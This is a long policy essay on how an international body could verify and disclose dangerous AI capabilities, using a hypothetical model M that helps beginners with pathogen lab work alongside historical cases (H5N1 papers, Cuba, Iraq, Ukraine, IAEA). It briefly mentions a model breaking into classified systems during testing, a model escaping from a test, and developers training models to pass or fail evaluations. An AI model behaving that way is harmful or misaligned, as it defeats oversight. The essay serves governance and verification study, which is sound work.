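California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, prohibits frontier developers from punishing certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. It also bars contracts that would prevent such reports, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for them. The protection covers staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so it would include the engineer but probably not a salesman who overheard her. It applies to reports made to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, but not to reports made to an international body. A state law also could not protect her from federal prosecution if her evidence included classified test results.

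The EU's AI Office, which supervises the most capable models under the AI Act, opened an anonymous reporting channel in November 2025. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has also protected people who report breaches of the Act, including contractors and former employees. But the directive leaves national rules on classified information in place. A dangerous capability is not in itself a breach of the Act, so an insider would normally have to report that the company had failed to assess the danger or deal with it.

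Companies have had effective ways of keeping people quiet. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The company dropped the practice after it became public and said it had never taken anyone's shares. OpenAI fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024, and he said a major reason was a security memo he had sent to the board. OpenAI denied that his concerns had led to his dismissal. Firing an employee in retaliation can weaken their evidence as well as harm them, because the company can then attribute anything they say to revenge.

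*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests paying informants, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. The Commission gives whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Rewards bring in more tips, including false ones, so a treaty body should pay only after it has confirmed the information. Asylum, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft includes, is more awkward, since Curveball seems to have lied to get it. But people in danger can't wait for a long investigation, so the body could at least offer them temporary shelter based on the risk they face, and make clear that a more alarming story will not improve the offer.

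### Tests a finding body could apply

The technical body should begin with the engineer's documents, checking whether her transcript matches the developer's logs, including the date and the version of M. It should also choose investigators to interview her more than once, some weeks apart. The investigators should keep full transcripts of these interviews, since the Americans had only reports of what Curveball said. Scher also lists polygraphs, but notes that scientists have not established that they are reliable for screening. A bad result would at most be a reason to ask more questions.

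The body can also interview everyone else. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) proposes regular interviews with developers' employees, partly because a company might block its staff from contacting inspectors. These interviews would also give the engineer some cover, since she would be one of many people talking to inspectors. Scher suggests that at least five employees from different divisions periodically sign a statement that no forbidden research is under way. A similar statement about test results would make it harder for two managers to hide a result.

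State B's report needs a different check. The managers were discussing the engineer's test, so their messages are independent evidence that it took place and that it worried them. They add very little evidence about whether M is dangerous, because the engineer and the managers are all relying on the same session. The body could ask State B to confirm that the engineer was not its source, which would reveal little else. The body should also record which conclusions depend on which reports, so that if a report turns out to be false, it can tell everyone who relied on it.

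The best check is a fresh evaluation. Nobody could produce Curveball's laboratories for inspection, but the technical body can run the engineer's prompts on M. Suppose her memo has raised belief that M is dangerous to 47%, and the body runs a trial that would come out positive 90% of the time if M is dangerous and 10% of the time if it is not. A positive result would raise that belief to 89%, and a negative one would lower it to 9%. The tip justifies running the trial, and the finding can rest on a result that other testers could repeat without knowing who the engineer is.

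A negative result deserves that much weight only if the body has tested the right model. Scher and Thiergart suggest using secure hardware to show that the model under evaluation is the one the developer trained or deployed. Until that works reliably, the engineer can help, because she knows how M answered her and may notice if the model the evaluators are testing behaves differently.

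## What can be published about a test result that is itself dangerous?

A new trial of M gives the technical body better evidence than any informant could, but it also produces dangerous material, because the volunteers' transcripts contain working laboratory advice. The body has to convince the world that the advice works without publishing it.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this sort of danger an information hazard, which *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines as a risk that comes from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. His categories, listed in *Types of information hazards*, include data hazards, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, where an attacker needs the details. In an idea hazard, the general idea is enough to enable harm. An attention hazard arises when somebody draws notice to information that was already available.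 The transcripts are a data hazard, while the announcement that M helped beginners is mainly an attention hazard. The body can't remove the attention hazard by redaction, because the announcement is the finding.

### The parts of a test

Some parts of a capability test are much more dangerous to publish than others.

| Part | Who could misuse it | What readers lose without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
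| Question set | Attackers, who learn which steps matter; developers, who can train a model to pass or fail | Any way to judge whether the questions measure the danger |
| Method of drawing out the capability | Anyone with access to the model, who can repeat it | Any way to tell a weak model from a weak attempt at testing it |
| The model's outputs | Attackers, who no longer need the model | The chance for other specialists to catch mistakes |
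| Score | Thieves and attackers choosing between models | The size of the effect |
| Comparison with human experts | Almost nobody | The meaning of the score |
| Conclusion | People who had not thought of using a model this way | Any public reason for the halt |

Publishing how experts scored on the same test adds little risk and helps readers interpret the result. A model's score of 60% on a virology test is more alarming if virologists get 30% than if they get 80%.

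The body can also publish some details of a part and withhold others. It should keep the prompts secret, which the developer may also want for commercial reasons, but it can disclose how long the testers worked, what tools the model had and whether its safeguards were on. It can publish an overall success rate but withhold the rate for each laboratory step, because those rates would show an attacker where the model helps most.

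### The bird flu papers

Biologists argued publicly about redaction in 2011 and 2012. Ron Fouchier's team in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin had each altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which often stand in for humans in flu research. H5N1 rarely infected people, but it had killed about 60% of those known to have caught it. The teams sent their papers to *Science* and *Nature*, and the US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a committee of outside experts, to review them. Its members spent more than five weeks on the review and exchanged hundreds of emails, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*.

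The board unanimously advised the journals to publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details needed to repeat the experiments. Its statement appears in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) points out that this was only advice, since the board had no legal authority over publication. Officials said they would set up a secure way to share the full details with scientists and health officials who needed them.

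In February 2012 the World Health Organization brought 22 people to Geneva, where they read the full and redacted versions of two papers under tight security. They could not say who would decide on access to the redacted details, or how to send them to laboratories around the world while keeping them confidential. Some thought a knowledgeable scientist could easily work out what was missing, because the methods were standard. The group agreed that redaction was not viable for either paper. No system for sharing the details confidentially was ever set up, and Ken Berns, a member of the American board, later said that "no agency was willing to take it on", according to *One Study, Two Paths*.

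Export law made the papers harder to share. Basic research is normally exempt from export controls, but only while scientists share it openly, as GBH's *Bird Flu Studies Mired in Export Control Law Limbo* (2012) explains. The two teams lost the exemption when they reluctantly agreed to limit who could read their work. The board then needed American and Dutch licences to let foreign experts at its next meeting read the revised papers, and the experts had to return their printed copies. In the United States, even talking to a foreigner abroad about unpublished research can require a licence, according to *A Holistic Assessment of the Risks and Benefits*, which examines a later dispute over horsepox. The technical body could face the same problem if it sent M's transcripts to specialists in other countries, so an agreement should settle in advance that export controls do not apply to the transcripts.

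The board reversed itself at the end of March, voting unanimously to publish Kawaoka's revised paper in full and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's after further clarifications. In the NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the majority concluded that the mutations did not seem to produce a virus that was both highly pathogenic and able to spread through the air between ferrets. It also thought that the data could help countries watch for dangerous strains, and that withholding the data could damage cooperation on pandemics. The six dissenters thought Fouchier's data would help an attacker immediately and directly.

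New evidence only partly explains the reversal. Michael Imperiale, another member, told NPR that officials had informed the board that the details could not be shared with only some people. Members who might still have preferred a restricted version had to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing.

The Dutch government still wanted Fouchier to apply for an export licence. He said he never would, although he risked up to six years in prison, according to CIDRAP News' *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study* (2012). By the end of April the government had agreed to grant the licence, according to KFF Health News' *Dutch Government Grants Export License Allowing Publication Of Controversial H5N1 Study* (2012). *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May, and *Science* published Fouchier's on 21 June with the full experimental details, according to CIDRAP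 News' *Fouchier study reveals changes enabling airborne spread of H5N1* (2012).

Redaction should be easier for M's transcripts than for the flu papers, because far fewer people need M's laboratory advice for defence. Flu laboratories around the world could use the details of the mutations to look for them in wild viruses. The technical body will still have to show the transcripts to a few specialists. It should choose them, obtain their licences and set up a secure reading room before it runs the trial, whereas the American board was asking for such a system only after it had the papers.

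### Born secret

The most extreme legal approach is the American rule for nuclear weapons data. The Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* gives the definition from the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which covers all information that officials have not declassified on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material such as plutonium, and the use of that material to produce energy. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because it is classified from the moment somebody conceives it.

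In 1979, the government tried to enforce the rule against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to print an article by Howard Morland, a freelance writer, on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland said that all his information came from unclassified sources. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, a federal court in Wisconsin blocked publication. Judge Robert Warren accepted that nobody could use the article to build a hydrogen bomb in a basement, but thought it might help a medium-sized country avoid some unsuccessful approaches. He reasoned that wrongly stopping the magazine would infringe the freedom of the press, but wrongly letting it publish could lead to nuclear annihilation.

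The order lasted only a few months. Physicists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to a senator listing published sources that revealed the secret. The Department of Energy classified their letter, but seven newspapers printed it anyway, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.)*. Another newspaper printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a private citizen, that also revealed the secret. The government dropped the case, and *The Progressive* published the article in November. By going to court, officials had created an attention hazard of their own, since everyone could tell from the case that Morland had got something right.

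Warren saw "no plausible reason why the public needs to know the technical details" to debate nuclear policy. This is also a good argument for withholding M's transcripts, but a weaker one. Everyone in 1979 already knew that hydrogen bombs worked, whereas people will argue about whether the danger from M exists at all, and the technical details are part of the evidence.

A born-secret rule for AI would have the practical advantage of classifying dangerous advice as soon as a model wrote it, even if the model produced thousands of pages before any official read them. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, consider the Atomic Energy Act a reasonable precedent for classifying AI research. They warn, however, that American courts would presume such a scheme unconstitutional unless the government could show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. Step-by-step instructions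 for a pathogen might meet that standard, but a success rate almost certainly would not. A treaty that borrowed the rule should therefore apply it to prompts and outputs, not to scores or conclusions.

### What developers and governments publish now

Developers already report dangerous tests in system cards, the documents they release with new models. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.1, a successor to one of the models in the June dispute, covers a threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses this threshold if it can replace the rare specialists a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit. Experts developed attack scenarios with the model and rated its help from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or simple web search) to 4 (insights that few experts could provide). Anthropic published the scale and a dot for each rating, but not the scenarios. The biologists'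 median rating was 2, which means the model saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemistry experts found the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0.

Another exercise avoided most of the secrecy problem by testing a defensive skill, so Anthropic could describe the task openly. Five biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect crops from an imaginary engineered disease. The graders could not reliably distinguish the plans of the plant disease specialists from those of the other biologists. Seven of the nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model.

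Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 did not cross the threshold. It was less sure about a lower threshold, for helping people with basic technical training make known weapons, and as a precaution treated the model as having crossed it. In the card for the earlier Mythos 5, it had also described one of its judgements as much less clear than for previous models.

Outsiders can use this information to check a developer's conclusions and tests. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agrees, on the public evidence, that the model probably does not cross the higher threshold. Its reviewers also found a possible flaw in an RNA design test because Anthropic had published the time and token limits, which would not help anyone make a weapon (tokens are the chunks of text that models process). The human competitors could spend two to three hours on the test, while the model had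 two hours of tool use and a million tokens, worth about $50. The reviewers estimated that the humans had two to ten times the resources, so the test may have understated what the model can do.

The reviewers could not check the experts' ratings in the same way. Outside specialists had taken part in the tests and outside organisations had helped design some of them, but Anthropic had not disclosed any independent assessment of its unpublished chemical and biological evidence. The reviewers wanted an outside assessor to see all of that evidence and publish a conclusion. METR (2026) has done this for a different risk. It reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 argument about AI that automates research, then updated its review and listed the differences between the two versions.

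*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for what developers should disclose about chemical and biological tests. It includes a three-page reporting template, written in consultation with 23 experts, that the technical body could adapt. Developers would explain what each test measures, how they ran it and how the result affected their decisions.

Developers can report how models compare on hacking tests without naming the software the models broke. Anthropic, for example, wrote that Mythos 5 was far ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at skills like developing exploits (working attacks that use a software flaw), but only modestly better than Mythos Preview. The details of a software flaw also become much less dangerous once everyone has fixed it, which is not true of advice on making a pathogen.

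The US government, with its classified cyber benchmark and its pause on public test reports, has become more secretive than the developers.

### The classified Mythos test

On 11 June, the day before the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models, Senator Mark Warner told a Senate hearing that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. Twelve days later, an unnamed official gave a milder account, saying that one of Anthropic's models had identified vulnerabilities in the systems, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026).

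A model can identify a vulnerability without being able to exploit it. The flaw may be real but sit in a program that no attacker could reach, or another layer of defence may make it useless. Mythos may have both found and exploited flaws, and the official may have mentioned only the finding because it was less embarrassing. Or Mythos may have only found flaws, and Warner may have wrongly described them as break-ins. Warner attributed the information to General Joshua Rudd, the head of the NSA, so it had passed through at least two people before it reached the public. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment to the Associated Press.

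Neither account specifies whether Mythos started outside the networks or had access to their source code, how much people helped, or how many systems the testers tried. Neither compares Mythos with human hackers or other models. The security experts who asked Lutnick to lift the directive argued that Mythos was not uniquely good at finding and exploiting flaws, and Warner's remark cannot show whether they were wrong.

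The NSA could have answered most of these questions in three sentences without naming a system. By then Warner had already told foreign spies, in very alarming terms, how weak the networks were. The NSA might have objected that even a percentage would reveal that weakness, but a careful summary could hardly have done more damage than Warner had.

### A public statement on model M

The technical body should write its own summary of the trial before a delegate improvises one. Suppose the agreement defines substantial help as a rise of at least 10 percentage points in the share of untrained people who complete the relevant laboratory work. The body would probably withhold the name of the harmless organism, because a specialist might guess which pathogen it stands for. State A could still repeat the trial with an organism of its own choice. The body could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint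 of the sealed file, so that it could not alter the evidence later without anyone noticing. With invented numbers, its statement might read:

> We find that model M gives people without laboratory training substantial help in making a dangerous pathogen. The agreement sets the threshold at a rise of 10 percentage points in the share who complete the relevant laboratory work. We randomly divided 120 untrained volunteers into two groups of 60, one using M with its safeguards off and the other using a search engine. Both groups had the same equipment and time, and worked on a harmless organism that requires similar techniques. The assessors did not know which group each volunteer was in. Twenty-seven volunteers succeeded with M and 9 with the search engine, a difference of 30 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 15 to 45). We did not test M on a dangerous organism. Five specialists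 read the transcripts and all believe that the help would carry over, though one expects a smaller effect. This is the least certain part of our finding. Real attackers may also be more or less persistent than our volunteers. We tested one version of M, ran no other trials of it, and did not measure how well its safeguards work. We are withholding the name of the organism, the prompts, the transcripts and the results for each step because they could help someone make a pathogen.

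## How can a state persuade other states without exposing its sources?

The technical body can describe its trial of M in public because it designed the trial and has to hide only the dangerous details. State B is in a harder position with the managers' messages, because it cannot publish them without exposing its source, and other governments have reason to doubt a rival's word.

Governments sometimes release some of their secret intelligence to persuade other governments, a practice called strategic declassification. They often lose the source as a result. In April 1986 President Reagan justified an air raid on Libya by describing secret messages between Tripoli and its mission in East Berlin about a nightclub bombing. Libya reportedly changed its codes afterwards.

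A state can sometimes use a commercial satellite photograph to make the same point as a spy's report without endangering the spy. If no such photograph is available, someone has to rewrite the report to protect the source.

### How to write a tearline

American agencies call the rewritten version a tearline. The name comes from printed reports with a shareable version at the bottom of the page, below a line where the reader could tear it off. The rules are in *Tearline Production and Dissemination*, a 2012 directive from the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence. It defines tearlines as portions of a report that give its substance without identifying sensitive sources, methods or operations.

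Under a rule known as originator control, the agency that produced the report (the originator) can decide who else may see or use the information. Threat reports that carry this restriction must normally include a tearline. For other reports, an agency that wants a tearline asks the originator for one and explains its purpose and intended readers. The originator generally has seven days to answer, or 24 hours if a threat is imminent. The requesting agency may propose wording, but the originator must approve it. If the originator refuses, it must give its reasons, and the requesting agency can appeal to the originator's head and then, through its own head, to the director of national intelligence. Separate rules on foreign disclosure apply if the reader is another government.

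The writer may leave out anything that would identify the source, as well as details of covert action and information that a foreign government supplied on restrictive terms. The facts and judgements that remain must be consistent with the original, so the writer can omit the name of a city but not a word such as "probably" that qualifies a judgement.

When a tearline passes on an unevaluated threat inside the United States, it must label the source "potentially credible" or "undetermined". If an agency changes its assessment of a source, it must tell everyone who received the tearline. In 2002, American officials failed to take a similar step when they left a known fabricator's report on Iraq in circulation.

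Suppose State B's intelligence service follows the same rules. Its full report on the managers might read:

> Secret. Originator controlled. Since January we have had an implant on a backup server that a contractor runs for M's developer. On 4 March it copied nine messages between the head of safety testing and the head of product about a test in which M helped a member of staff get past a mistake that usually stops beginners [laboratory step named here]. The head of testing wrote, "This one frightens me." The head of product replied that it frightened her too but that a single run proved little, and asked him to leave it out of the quarterly report. We have seen no sign that anyone repeated the test. Material from this server has been accurate before. We have no second source. We have high confidence that both managers were alarmed. We cannot judge whether M would help most beginners.

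The tearline might read:

> Earlier this year, two managers at M's developer discussed in writing an internal test in which M helped someone get past a mistake that usually stops beginners in laboratory work. Both were alarmed, though one thought a single run proved little. We have seen no sign that anyone repeated the test. Our only source has direct access and has been accurate before. We have high confidence that both managers were alarmed, but we cannot judge whether M would help most beginners.

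This version omits the server, the date, the job titles and the quotations, since State A could search the developer's systems for the exact words. It omits the laboratory step because that step is hazardous. It also omits the request to leave the test out of the quarterly report, because only two people knew about it. This last omission weakens the case, since the request was the best evidence that the developer was hiding something.

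All the doubts remain. A careless writer might have written "Executives at M's developer know that it can help make a pathogen", which protects the server equally well but is false. It is harder to decide whether to keep the words "in writing", because they show State A where to look for the leak, but without them a reader cannot tell whether State B has a record of the conversation or only gossip about it.

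### Cuba, 1962

In October 1962 the United States had to convince other countries that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. Its ambassador to the UN, Adlai Stevenson, was poorly placed to do this. Eighteen months earlier he had shown the UN a photograph of a bomber with Cuban markings as proof that defectors from Cuba's air force had raided the island. The CIA had painted the markings on, apparently without Stevenson's knowledge. When Stevenson confronted the Soviet ambassador, Valerian Zorin, in the Security Council on 25 October, Zorin reminded the Council of the photograph.

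This time Stevenson had aerial photographs of the missile sites, including some of the same countryside before and after construction began. Showing them revealed fairly little, because U-2 spy planes had taken the crucial ones and the Soviet Union already knew about the U-2. It had tracked U-2 flights on radar since 1956 and shot one of the planes down in 1960. With the photographs, Stevenson could also make his case without mentioning Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel whose stolen missile manuals had helped American analysts recognise what the pictures showed.

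Other governments could have their own experts study the photographs. They could not visit the sites, although Stevenson offered to direct a UN team to them if Cuba would let one in. On 28 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw the missiles. The photographs helped win support for the American position, but the naval blockade, a promise not to invade Cuba and a secret promise to remove American missiles from Turkey probably mattered much more to Khrushchev. The photographs were also incomplete. Soviet nuclear warheads were already on the island, and American analysts never located them during the crisis.

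### Iraq, 2003

Colin Powell's presentation to the Security Council on 5 February 2003 resembled Stevenson's but showed much less. Powell had satellite photographs, recordings of Iraqi officers, and drawings of the mobile laboratories that Curveball had invented. Both men's photographs needed an expert to explain them, but Stevenson's showed missiles, while Powell's showed bunkers and trucks, and his case depended on what was inside them.

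Powell also changed the words of a genuine recording when he presented it to the Security Council. In the State Department's own translation, one Iraqi officer reminds another of a message telling him to inspect the scrap areas and the abandoned areas. Powell said the message was to "clean out" those areas and make sure nothing was there, which turned an order to search for banned weapons into an order to hide them. His version would fail the test that American agencies now apply to a tearline.

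UN inspectors working in Iraq at the time could check some of Powell's claims. On 14 February their head, Hans Blix, told the Council that the movement of munitions at one site in Powell's photographs could just as easily have been routine. On 7 March the IAEA's director, Mohamed ElBaradei, reported no evidence that Iraq had wanted its aluminium tubes for enriching uranium, as Powell had suggested. The United States failed to win the Council's support for a war and invaded with its allies on 20 March. Investigators later found no stockpiles of banned weapons.

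This still damaged the British government's credibility ten years later. In August 2013 a nerve gas attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and British intelligence judged it highly likely that the Syrian government was responsible. The prime minister, David Cameron, admitted to parliament that Iraq had poisoned public opinion against this sort of claim. MPs rejected his motion on a military response by 285 votes to 272, though some would have opposed any new war in the Middle East whatever the evidence. Within weeks, UN inspectors confirmed that somebody had used sarin.

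### Ukraine, 2022

Before Russia invaded Ukraine, American and British officials disclosed intelligence in small pieces instead of in one big presentation. In early December 2021 the Americans released satellite photographs and an estimate that Russia was planning an offensive with up to 175,000 troops. In January Britain named a Ukrainian politician it believed Moscow was considering as a puppet leader. In February the Americans said Russia was planning to film a fake Ukrainian atrocity, with actors as mourners, as a pretext for invasion.

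Outsiders could check only part of what the United States had disclosed. Commercial satellite companies were publishing their own pictures of the Russian build-up, so hardly anybody disputed that the troops were there. Outsiders had no similar way to check the claim about the film. When a reporter asked for the declassified evidence, the State Department's spokesman replied that he had just delivered it, meaning his own statement. No film matching the description is known to have appeared, which could mean that the disclosure stopped it or that the plan was never serious.

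Many allies still doubted that Russia would invade. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when the invasion began and had to leave by road. General Thierry Burkhard, the head of France's armed forces, told *Le Monde* in March that French intelligence had expected the conquest of Ukraine to take a monstrous toll and thought that Russia had other options. The French and the Americans could see the same tanks but disagreed about what Vladimir Putin would do with them. The best evidence of his intentions was secret, and some European officials complained that Washington had shared its conclusions without the underlying intelligence.

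Iraq was the other reason to doubt the American warnings. Antony Blinken, the secretary of state, brought it up at the Security Council on 17 February 2022, saying that he had come to prevent a war, not to start one. This was a decent argument, because the Americans had much less to gain from a false alarm than in 2003. Russia invaded Ukraine a week later, as the Americans had warned. Their disclosures had not deterred Putin, but had given allies time to prepare sanctions, which followed within days. American officials also wrongly expected Kyiv to fall quickly, so their accuracy about the invasion was a poor guide to their accuracy about its outcome.

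### Showing what a model can do

Analysts from different countries see much the same thing when they look at a missile launcher. But an AI model's ability to help a beginner appears only in a test, which other governments may be unable to repeat because they don't have the model. A transcript of the test is weaker evidence because anyone could fabricate one.

Events may never settle the argument either. The warnings about Ukraine became credible because they failed to prevent the invasion, which proved them right. If a halt succeeds and nobody makes a pathogen with M's help, sceptics can say that nobody would have made one anyway.

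A supervised demonstration might be more persuasive than a document. Suppose State A discovers that a model is very good at breaking into computers and wants State B to stop training similar models. It invites State B's specialists to watch the model run on isolated machines. The visitors bring a small computer network that they built themselves, so that State A cannot have prepared the model for it. They watch the model break in, then try an older public model on the same network for comparison. A hidden team of human hackers could perhaps fake one break-in, but would struggle to fake fifty in an hour. The visitors can take their own notes home without State A having to give them the model's weights or the prompts.

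A demonstration for pathogens would take longer, because volunteers would have to do weeks of laboratory work. State B should bring some of its own volunteers and choose the harmless organism.

The end of the Cuban missile crisis offers a loose precedent. Fidel Castro would not let inspectors onto the island, so Soviet crews uncovered the missiles on the decks of departing ships and American planes photographed them. But a missile on a deck is easier to judge than a model in a locked building. State A could have trained M on similar break-ins to make it look more dangerous than the version State A normally uses. The visitors would also learn that the capability is achievable, which might encourage State B to build it.

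Also, only a state that has the model can give a demonstration. State B has read some messages about M, so it has nothing to demonstrate. At best, it can give the technical body its tearline and any safe detail that would help the body repeat the test.

### Why a rival may suspect a trick

A state that is ahead in AI has a motive to exaggerate a danger, as does a state that is behind. The state that is ahead may call for a halt once it has the model it wants, or keep training in secret while its rival obeys the halt. Either state might use a warning as an excuse to demand access to the other's laboratories.

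American and Chinese officials have many reasons for such suspicions. In September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*, 2026). On 16 November, three days before the two presidents met, the United States further restricted Chinese access to advanced AI chips (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). If Washington had warned Beijing that week about a dangerous Chinese model, Chinese officials could reasonably have seen the warning as another attempt to slow China down.

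American officials may be suspicious of Chinese warnings too. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, wants the two countries to discuss "globally applicable rules and standards" for AI, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, has rejected any attempt to build "a globalist scheme of control". An official with that view might see a Chinese warning as a step towards such a scheme.

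A warning is more believable if the state that gives it also makes a sacrifice. State A could stop its own developers first and let inspectors confirm it, or report a danger in its own model before complaining about anyone else's. Either step would be hard for a government that thinks it is in a race.

### The US-China dialogue and incident channel

The United States and China have agreed to set up a channel that could carry some warnings of this kind. According to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026), Bessent proposed an AI alert system to Chinese officials at trade talks in Manhattan on 20 September 2026 and kept chip export controls out of the proposal. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry described an exchange during the talks as the first AI dialogue between the two countries.

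Both governments announced the agreement at the end of that week, after President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" for the two countries "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI", the Trump administration's name for AI. The next exchange would take place by November, and there would be "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". China's State Council used almost the same words but called the technology AI, although the White House had said that both leaders agreed to the new name.

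Stan noted that the White House did not define "incident." Berkowitz (2026) added in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear what the two sides would tell each other.

Bessent was more specific on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also described the channel as a direct way for them to alert each other to serious incidents. China's public summary did not mention testing practices, and neither government had said who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

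The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for more communication and coordination on AI's safety risks, but does not mention a session of the AI dialogue. BigGo Finance reported that Trump told NBC they had agreed it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant. Five days later, a caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next dialogue as set for November. It is therefore unclear whether the promised exchange took place, unless the presidents' own conversation counts.

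China and the United States have promised to exchange views and set up a way to communicate about incidents, but neither has publicly committed to sharing evidence. Under those terms, either could report that one of its models had escaped from a test and decline to share any logs. The channel also seems a poor fit for a case like M's. Bessent described it as a way for a government to report an incident involving its own models, but State B would be making an accusation about someone else's model. A worrying test result also may not count as an incident.

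Even an alert without details could be risky. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the two countries lack shared criteria for when to give notice and how to respond, so one might mistake a technical accident for an attack. A short tearline with each alert would help by giving the type of model, what it did, how the government knows and how sure it is.

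Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, suggests starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, though he warns that distrust could hinder them. Testing methods would be a sensible first subject. If American and Chinese testers used the same method to measure how much a model helps beginners, China could run an American test on its own models and see whether they had the same problem, without either country handing over a model or naming a source.

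## How have international bodies handled information that states supply in confidence?

State B could show the managers' messages to the technical body in confidence and let the body investigate, instead of trying to persuade other governments directly. Nuclear inspectors, sanctions monitors and war crimes prosecutors all take secret information from governments in this way, though their rules differ a good deal.

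### The disclosure dilemma

The political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson call State B's problem a disclosure dilemma. In *The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019), they argue that states often want to reveal that another state has broken the rules but fear exposing the sources and methods they used to find out. Their later book, *Secrets in Global Governance*, splits the dilemma into an incrimination benefit and an adaptation cost, and a state that faces only one of these has an easy decision. The incrimination benefit is what a state gains by showing that someone else cheated, or that it didn't. The adaptation cost is the harm it suffers when others change their behaviour because of what it revealed. When Germany released drone photographs during the Yugoslav wars, for example, Serbian leaders learned what it could see and had time to destroy mass graves.

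Carnegie and Carson's solution is an organisation that can keep secrets. It needs secure storage, rules on who may read what, and penalties for staff who leak. It can then receive the evidence, check it and publish only its conclusion. They think international organisations should protect information when it is sensitive, whereas scholars had mostly thought of them as a way to pass information on. By their count, almost half of international organisations have some process for handling sensitive material.

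"The Disclosure Dilemma", by Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson, uses new data on intelligence that states disclosed to the IAEA and analyses every known case of nuclear proliferation. It finds that when the agency got better at protecting intelligence, states shared more of it and the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell. The increase in sharing is easy to believe, but the fall in suspected facilities is harder to attribute to the agency's secrecy, because states give up nuclear projects for many reasons. The agency became much more willing to use intelligence after the 1991 Gulf War, when inspectors discovered how much Iraq had hidden. At about the same time, the Cold War ended and South Africa dismantled its bombs.

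This solution gives suppliers a lot of influence, because governments can share or withhold secrets to steer an organisation's scrutiny towards their rivals and away from their friends. State B, for example, can report M and say nothing about its own developers. The technical body could limit this influence by testing every country's leading models on a regular schedule, whether or not anyone has sent a tip.

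An international body will still need tips from intelligence agencies. James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, points out in *International Verification and Intelligence* (2014) that these agencies are better at finding the first signs of cheating, while inspectors can visit a site to confirm or disprove those signs because governments regard the inspectors as legitimate.

### Iran's "alleged studies"

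The IAEA's longest test of this arrangement began in 2005, when it learned that a member state had obtained over a thousand pages of documents about Iran, including letters, reports, slides, videos and engineering drawings. The documents described three projects: making a uranium compound called green salt, testing high explosives, and redesigning the nose of a missile to hold a new payload. Together, the projects looked like work on a nuclear weapon, and the agency called them the "alleged studies".

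In early 2008 the IAEA showed Iran some of the material and asked for an explanation. The agency had received much of the material only in electronic form and had no permission to give Iran copies, according to the *Introductory Statement by Director General Mohamed ElBaradei to the IAEA Board* (2008). Iran blamed the United States for the restriction, in a statement that appears in Iran Watch's *U.S. Ignores Outcome of IAEA Technical Examination of its Allegations*.

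The restriction weakened the most important part of the case, the evidence that the three projects were connected. The connection mattered because explosives tests and missile work have ordinary military uses. ElBaradei told the agency's Board that some of the documents he could not release supposedly showed this connection, and that releasing those that would not help anyone build a bomb would clearly help his investigation. The agency later acknowledged that in May 2008 it had been unable to show Iran the link between the uranium project and the missile project.

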